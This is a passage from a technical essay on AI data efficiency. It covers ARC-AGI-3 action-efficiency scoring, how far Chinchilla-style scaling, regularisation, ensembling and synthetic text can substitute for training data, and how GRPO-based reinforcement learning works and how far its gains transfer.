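Squaring penalizes inefficiency heavily. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The table shows the scoring for an invented five-level game in which the model fails at the fourth level.

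| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not reached | 0% | 0 |

The model scores 11.25% on this game, and the overall result is the average over all games. A model can earn extra credit for beating the baseline. The formula caps the ratio of human to model actions at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 132%, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. Another cap prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for later levels the model doesn't complete. In the example, the model couldn't score more than 40%, however few actions it took on the first three levels. To save money, the foundation stops a model on a level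 once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline.

Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. The score therefore measures how much a player needs to observe, which is close to data efficiency, but not how much computation the player uses. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the foundation's benchmarks, treats action efficiency as learning efficiency and expresses hope that the score will allow the first formal comparison between people and AI.

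At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%, so Claude Opus 4.6 was failing most first levels or wasting many moves on them. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the control program that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember. A model would score about the same if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched people on most of the games and failed the others.

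The run cost $26,000, or about $470 for each of the 55 games in the set. The foundation's human testers cost about $20 a game.

### Efficient learning or earlier training

Astra's score depends heavily on its memory. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

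Some of the low scores before Astra may therefore be due to models forgetting what they had worked out. But memory can't explain the whole rise, because Sol scored only 7.8% on the standard harness, according to TNW, about an eighth of Astra's score under the same conditions.

The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models for the two earlier versions of its benchmark, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched number codes to colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of repetitions, the model needs to learn little during the real test.

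Training for the new games is harder because the private ones are deliberately unlike the public ones. Before release, a harness developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A prize winner whose entry ARC Prize described also found that scores on the public games did not predict scores on the private ones well. These results make it less likely that a developer could reach 62.7% by tuning a model to the 25 public games. They don't rule out training on a huge variety of invented games, and the foundation can't inspect what Astra trained on.

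The most informative evidence is ARC Prize's report that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. EMPA's approach is similar, but its creators supplied the language and many of the assumptions, while Astra's came from training. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably with the second harness. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, praises "how efficiently it learns" in a comment published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

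Astra probably learns the rules of a small new game from about as little experience as a person does, but only because of an enormous amount of earlier training. Its marginal data efficiency on these games is high, though its total data efficiency, which counts that earlier training, may not have improved. This is evidence against Patel's claim that trained models need far more teaching than people for each new skill, at least for skills that a person can learn in minutes and that are tested by tasks with a clear win. It is much weaker evidence about skills that take a person years to learn.

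To find out how much practice on similar games helped Astra, a developer would have to train a comparable model with all such games removed from its data. Byrnes proposes a similar experiment that removes linear algebra.

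## How far larger models and more computation can replace data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", because even an infinitely large network would need about a tenth of the data.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Patel's factor of ten comes from a formula published by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then looked for a formula that would predict each model's final loss, and settled on

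L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word comes next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, however well it is trained. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. A term with a larger exponent shrinks faster as N or D grows.

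Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford a bigger model only by training it on less text. The compute-optimal point is the division between size and text that gives the lowest loss. Patel's factor follows from it in four steps:

1. At the compute-optimal point, making the model 1% bigger and cutting the text by 1% leaves both the computation and the loss almost unchanged. That is true only if a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b.
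2. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a)·B/D^b.
3. As N grows without limit, the size term vanishes. The data term can then rise to (1 + b/a) times its old value without raising the total loss.
4. Since the data term is B/D^b, this divides the data needed by (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents give a factor of 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the published values had made the fit worse. Their exponents, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give a factor of 7.1. The corrected formula also implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is compute-optimal, whereas the original fitted formula implied about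 70. The lower figure agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with how they trained Chinchilla.

No developer can build an infinite network, so the table applies the corrected formula to finite increases in size, starting from a compute-optimal model.

| Increase in parameters | Reduction in data for the same loss | Increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
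| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 20 times | 4.1 times | 4.8 times |
| 100 times | 5.3 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 times | 160 times |
| Unlimited | 7.1 times | Unlimited |

The first reductions in data require little extra computation, but later ones require far more. Patel assumes that a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters and the brain 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a brain-sized model would be 20 times as large and need about a quarter of the data.

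Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and the algebra mostly supports this. The factor can't exceed e^(1/a), whatever the value of b. With a = 0.34, that limit is 19. A thousandfold saving would require a to be below 0.145, less than half of either fitted value.

### Where the derivation is weakest

The derivation applies the formula to huge networks with little data, which is where the formula fits worst. Besiroglu and colleagues left five models, all with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, out of their main fit because the models' losses were unexpectedly high, in some cases 70% above those of models trained with similar computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice about dividing a computing budget between model size and data, but that advice concerns models in which the two are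 balanced.

Researchers at Meta have proposed a formula that fits unbalanced models better. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the original formula allows, since it treats their effects as independent. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

On two large sets of training runs, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula predicted models outside the fitted range more accurately. The compute-optimal condition stays the same, and k cancels out of the derivation because it applies to both sides, so the saving is still (1 + b/a)^(1/b). With the new fitted exponents, that is a factor of 7.7 to 8.6 on one set of runs and 2.6 to 2.7 on the other. Correcting this weakness in the formula therefore doesn't strengthen the case that larger models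 can replace data.

The starting point matters much more. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them for far longer than is compute-optimal, on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Much of that text only compensates for the model's small size, and a larger model could do without it. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula gives a size term of 0.173 and a data term of only 0.031. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could rise to 0.204 at the same loss. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 175, to 91 billion tokens. The original formula gives a factor of 81.

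So part of the apparent gap can come from a commercial decision to keep models small. But even 91 billion tokens is over 450 times what Patel thinks a person takes in by age 18. His factor of ten is about right for the models he has in mind. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would train on 100 trillion tokens, which is within the range he gives for leading models.

The formula also assumes that a model sees each token once and that the rest of the training recipe stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find models and training methods that raise the exponents. The formula estimates how well a model trained from scratch will predict text, but it does not directly measure how many examples the finished model needs to learn a new task.

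### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed amount of text is to train on it for several epochs, or complete passes. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, more tokens mean both more information and more training steps, whereas repetition adds only steps. According to *q0* (2026), a paper on training with many epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated text was nearly as valuable as new text for about four epochs, after which its value declined. Training for four epochs can therefore reduce the text needed by almost three-quarters, but it doesn't reduce the computation.

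In their formula, repeating tokens helps less each time but never hurts. In practice, too much repetition makes a model worse because the model overfits, meaning it learns accidental details of its training text that don't help with new text. Repetition and larger networks both increase this risk.

### Unlimited computation and 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, asked how well a model could do with limited text but unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's estimate for an 18-year-old. They first tried the standard approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model, choosing the best number of epochs for each size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

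They then increased the regularisation, which means anything that discourages overfitting. The kind they used, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, and a pattern that recurs throughout the text does this more than a detail that appears once. The best setting for the larger models was 3.2, while the usual setting is 0.1. With enough weight decay, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed

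L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34, so it does depend on the recipe. But a higher exponent also means that the benefit of size runs out sooner. By this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the 3.43 that an infinitely large one would reach.

Ensembling, which means training several models and averaging their predictions, lowered the loss further. Each model started from different random parameters and saw the text in a different order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

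Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of ensembles with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. A passage often contains several clues to what comes next, any one of which may be enough. A single network tends to learn one clue and neglect the rest, while networks with different starting points learn different ones. *q0* explains that an ensemble needs members that are accurate but make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues got the best ensembles from members that overfitted slightly, trained with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model.

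To express these gains as savings in data, they estimated how much text the standard approach would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Basis | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong regularisation, one model with 1.4 billion parameters | Trained model | 2.09 times |
| Strong regularisation, one infinitely large model | Extrapolation | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | Trained models | 3.75 times |
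| Unlimited ensemble of infinitely large models | Extrapolation | 5.17 times |

Five ordinary models achieve most of the saving without the extrapolation. The best ensemble also did 9% better on average than the best model without the extra regularisation on tests of simple science and common-sense questions. A user can get most of the ensemble's benefit by running a single model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one model, the same size as each member, on that text and the original data. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

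They repeated the comparison with larger amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated saving stayed above fivefold. The fitted curves for the different methods fell at nearly the same rate and towards nearly the same floor, which implies a constant saving at any scale. That prediction is based on four amounts of text, the largest of which is thousands of times smaller than a leading model's training data.

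*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also found that, with 100 million tokens, ensembling lets the loss keep falling as computation increases. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best possible result depends on the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. But reaching that result can take so many sequential updates that even a developer with plenty of chips would run out of time.

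### Writing new text from old

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from Yang and colleagues, uses computation to generate more training text. It finds pairs of similar documents in the existing training text and trains a model to write the second document after reading the first. It then runs that model over the whole collection and adds the new documents to the training text. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it can miss that two documents express the same idea in different ways. To write a good second document, the model has to infer the idea the two share.

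Yang and colleagues tested this on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, much closer to commercial scale than Kim and colleagues' experiments. Training on the new documents helped more than repeating the original text.

The best result was 60% of the improvement in question answering from 20 times as much text. The first extra text helps most, so the saving is less than twelvefold (60% of 20). If accuracy improved with data as the scaling law's data term does, about four times as much text would bring that 60%. Accuracy may not follow the law so closely, so four is only a rough estimate.

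### Starting with patterns instead of words

Training on Lee and colleagues' grid patterns seemed likely to save both data and computation. The patterns come from neural cellular automata, in which a small random network repeatedly updates every cell in a grid of random symbols according to its neighbours. The researchers discard the simplest grids, which are those a file-compression program can shrink the most, then train the language model to predict how each remaining grid will develop.

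Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a gain but traced much of it to poor initial parameter values. They measured it in perplexity, which is e^L, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Under Lee and colleagues' original settings, the patterns lowered perplexity by 5.4%, equivalent to a fall of about 0.06 in loss. They then started training with smaller random values for the parameters that represent each token. Both models improved, but the one trained without the patterns improved more, and the gap closed.

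With the best starting values for each method, the patterns still gave some benefit to models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child encounters. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. This fits the idea that a good prior matters most when a learner has little data.

Even then, training on the patterns helped only when it was added to the usual amount of computation. When Stern and colleagues fixed the total computation, training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of text gave a lower loss than using part of the computation for patterns. The models also forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they moved on to text. Mixing in patterns throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

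### How much of the gap is left

Multiplying all these savings would count some of them twice. Kim and colleagues' factor of 5.17 already includes the gain from unlimited model size, and it is measured against a standard approach that repeats its text. Yang and colleagues' improvement is also measured against training on repeated text. The scaling law's factor of 7 to 8.5, by contrast, is measured against a compute-optimal model trained on each piece of text once.

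Even if larger models, repeated data, regularisation, ensembling and rewritten text together reduced the data needed a hundredfold, which is a generous assumption, a model that now needs 10 trillion tokens would still need hundreds of times as much text as a person. Core Automation is aiming for the same hundredfold reduction.

Kim and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the loss with unlimited text would be about 1.9. With 200 million tokens, the standard approach ends about 1.8 above that minimum, and their best method with unlimited computation would end about 1.3 above it. Unlimited computation would thus remove about a third of the avoidable loss. At the rate their curves fall, halving the rest would take 18 to 20 times as much text.

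These methods lower the loss curve without making it fall faster, which supports Patel's claim that scaling up current models won't match people, but doesn't show that people learn in a fundamentally different way. A new training method might produce a steeper curve, and nobody has established how low a model's loss must be for it to reason as well as a person. People may need much less text partly because they can become good researchers without learning to predict every kind of web page.

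The estimates also concern total data efficiency. A company that has already pretrained a model cares more about how much additional data the model needs to learn the next skill, which a pretraining curve doesn't measure.

### Whether training has become more data-efficient

Patel, and Davidson in his essay for Forethought, both find it unclear whether training has become much more data-efficient. The usual measure of software progress, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, can't resolve this because it improves when developers choose better text or use more of it, as well as when they find better learning methods.

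Some of the best-known progress in using computation efficiently came from training on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times bigger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and trained on almost five times as much text with the same computation. It did better on a wide range of tests.

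The ratio of training text to model size has risen from about one token per parameter in Gopher to 20 in Chinchilla and about 2,000 in some later small models. Developers were choosing to train smaller models on more text, so a raw count of training tokens would wrongly suggest that learning methods had got worse.

That choice made sense while text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows by only 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. As text becomes the scarcer resource, developers have more reason to use methods such as ensembling. In published experiments, researchers have used such methods to get several times more from small amounts of text than the standard approach does. These experiments don't show whether companies have adopted the methods for their largest models.

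A fair measurement would train models on the same text using the best methods from different years, with as much computation as each method could use. Stern and colleagues describe a benchmark, slowrun, that comes close. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens and almost unlimited computation, so scores can improve only if models learn more from the same text.

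## How reinforcement learning works and how far its gains transfer

Pretraining curves don't cover reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of what a model learns afterwards. For automating research, it matters how much a model learns from each attempt and whether it also gets better at tasks it hasn't practised.

### One round of training

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the mathematics model DeepSeekMath. One round works like this:

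1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
2. A verifier scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are.
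5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive result more probable and the tokens in attempts with a negative result less probable.

Researchers call the result of step 4 the advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation

| Successes out of 8 | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
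| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A success or failure that is rare in its group has a large effect. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Verma's first run was stuck this way, scoring zero for 156 steps.

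GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, including any wrong turns that the model later corrected. The method can still work because wrong turns should be more common in failed attempts. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, called a value function, to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

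### What a model can learn from one result

A group is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure. If the model succeeds with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of this is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Information theory also limits how much the model can learn from each result. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. A pass-or-fail result carries, on average,

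−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 47% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 99 in 100 | 8% | 47% | 0.08 |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer has to run about 16 groups of 64, or roughly a thousand attempts, to get one group that contains a success. At 1 in 10, almost every group of 64 contains one, which is why developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations first. The last row matters for reliability because a model that already succeeds 99% of the time learns very little from more practice on the same task.

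### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compares these amounts with what a model can learn in pretraining. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he notes that specifying one token from a typical model's vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A trained model can already predict much of the text, so he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

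In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail scoring, a model gets at most one bit of information per completed attempt. Ord estimates that models were writing over 10,000 tokens per attempt when developers began training them on long reasoning. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens would have supplied about 30,000 bits. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that an attempt needs about a million tokens, so the ratio of pretraining bits to reinforcement learning bits is about 3 million to one. The ratio rises as tasks get longer. He quotes Steve Newman's remark that a model learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit of learning per month.

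Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less. A score that gives credit for partial success can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use.

Even so, Ord expects the difference to matter, and he has to explain why reinforcement learning has worked so well. He hypothesizes that it gives models deep skills in a narrow range of tasks. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became far better than people at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so progress on one test used to be a good sign of progress elsewhere. He expects this to become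 less true as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

### Few bits, but the right ones

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on Beren Millidge's website, disputes the word "inefficiency". Millidge once agreed with Ord's reasoning but couldn't reconcile it with the results. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred to a few thousand steps. It sometimes produces large gains in just ten steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining produce nothing comparable.

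According to Millidge, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model information at every token. This suggests that the gains from reinforcement learning don't come simply from good attempts being excellent training data. He concludes that the content of the information matters more than the amount. Reinforcement learning gives the model very little information, but all of it concerns success at the task, whereas most of the words a model predicts in pretraining have nothing to do with whether it could complete a given task.

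This also explains why reinforcement learning needs a strong base model. A few bits of task-relevant information can adjust a model that can nearly do a task, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work they want it to do. Millidge thinks people similarly learn a new video game quickly because they already know how to see and act, and need only a small adjustment. That agrees with Knoche's view that much of the human advantage comes from what people already know.

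Millidge is no more optimistic than Ord about transfer. He thinks reinforcement learning makes a model much better at the tasks it is trained on, but has little effect on other tasks or makes the model slightly worse at them. He also doubts that pretraining generalises far, and thinks it only appears to because ordinary text contains so many different tasks. He labels the essay speculative and reports no measurements of his own. But if he is right, the number of bits per attempt is a poor guide to how much a model will improve at the task it is trained on.

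### Whether it is getting more efficient

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Early increases were affordable because developers started with so little reinforcement learning, but Ord expects further ones to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

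Low information per attempt can't fully explain such poor returns. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining, its progress curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The curve would flatten if attempts kept getting longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps completed, then 100 times as much computation allows only 10 times as many steps.

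Better methods could offset this. On a page by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, one participant asked for the best evidence that reinforcement learning is becoming more data-efficient, apart from models getting better at noticing their own mistakes. The reply was that there isn't great evidence of recent algorithmic improvements, but there are indirect reasons to expect some: companies have a strong incentive to find them, many papers claim to have done so, and some advances in pretraining should carry over. Smarter base models probably also learn more from each attempt. But the companies haven't published figures, so outsiders can't tell, for instance, how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's large improvement over 3.5 Sonnet came from better algorithms.

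Companies' incentive to improve data efficiency shows only that they are trying, so progress is as hard to establish for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Most of their experiments concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning training scored by a verifier. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with success rate p, it is

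pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each, its average success rate has risen from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves A and solves B 92% of the time, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

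Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families of open models, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

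To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions. Guessing is also very unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the solutions they gave after reinforcement learning. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve.

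Even if they are right, reliability is valuable in research. A model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise that answer, which is hard without a verifier. Gains in reliability also compound over the steps of a task. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. The model hasn't learned any new steps, but it can now usually do a task that it almost never completed before. It still can't do a task containing a step it never gets right.

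Other researchers dispute the finding itself. Work on prolonged training, including ProRL (2025), holds that models can learn to solve problems the base model can't if training goes on long enough. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the totals in studies like Yue's hide real gains. A problem that a model solves in one of every eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100%, so more training on it can barely raise that figure. But that training still narrows the set of solutions the model favours, which can make it fail other problems.

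Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised its single-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve a substantial number of problems that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

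Chen and colleagues also updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and this raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard tests. Those problems would have had no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score and so leaves zero when every attempt scores the same. Their method gives a wrong answer −1 and doesn't subtract the average, so the model can still learn to avoid that answer. How much a model can gain at the edge of its ability therefore depends partly on the training method.

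Several other papers suggest that reinforcement learning is most likely to produce something new by combining skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can practise small steps it already manages and join them into chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) accepts that models may combine skills from pretraining in this way, but finds it unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training struggles to teach new reasoning because the problems that most need it have no successful attempts to learn from.

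Studies of models' internal workings offer mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces new behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end, and presents them as evidence of new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The results are compatible because they concern different features.

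The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that training mostly makes a model more consistent at tasks the base model already succeeds at, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability. This is a reasonable summary of the evidence, though most of the experiments used small models and mathematics problems. If the same holds for research, reinforcement learning could improve a model's judgement only when the base model already shows good judgement some of the time.

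### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

These experiments mostly train and test models on the same kind of problem. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between tasks with a known answer and ordinary conversation. Yin and colleagues varied the practice questions and the scoring method separately and kept the rest of the training the same. Earlier comparisons had changed both together, so nobody could tell which mattered.

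Each version started from the same base model of 4 billion parameters and trained on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes, using PPO. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many fields, or everyday chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The training score came either from a verifier that checked the final answer or from a reward model that rated the whole response without access to a correct answer. The conversation scores in the table show how often a judge model rated the response above one from an older GPT-4 model.

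| Prompts | Scored by | Mathematics (MATH500) | Harder mathematics (AIME) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 26.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 64.2% | 29.9% |
| Many fields | Verifier | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 65.9% | 35.1% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 65.8% | 34.3% |
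| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 73.7% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 12.9% | 81.1% | 76.6% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 61.2% |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference in mathematics and programming, but both mattered for conversation. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, yet the chat-trained model did almost as well on MATH500 as the mathematics-trained model. It fell behind only on the hardest problems. In conversation, the AlpacaEval score never exceeded 35.1% when training used a verifier, and another model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts reached only 30.3%. When training used a reward model, the score rose as the prompts became more open-ended.

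The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model and in a model from another family, although the latter gained much less in mathematics. A second judge model gave lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained version first.

Verifier training did improve conversation, however. Training on mathematics problems produced about 70% of the largest improvement on Arena-Hard and 45% of the largest on AlpacaEval. Some of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. A quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard responses ran until they reached the length limit, compared with about 3% after the mathematics training.

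The transfer to mathematics seems to draw more on ability the models already had than on new learning. Training on a thousand chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%, and few of those prompts can have taught the model any mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so the models had learned more than how to present their answers correctly. The researchers suggest that the reward model may have learned to favour correct reasoning. Better presentation probably explains more of the gain in programming, where early scores depended mostly on how quickly each model picked up the expected format.

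The order of training also affected the result. A model trained first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, better than either kind of training alone. But its AlpacaEval score was 48.8%, well below the 61.2% from chat training alone. When a model trained on chat was then trained on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell to 52.2%.

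The result suggests that training on problems with answer keys will miss much of the possible improvement in open-ended research unless that research is also rewarded. But a reward model is much easier to train for conversation than for research, because people can judge a chat response in a minute or two. The study also used only single replies, written with the model's extended reasoning switched off.

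### Seventeen hundred coding tasks

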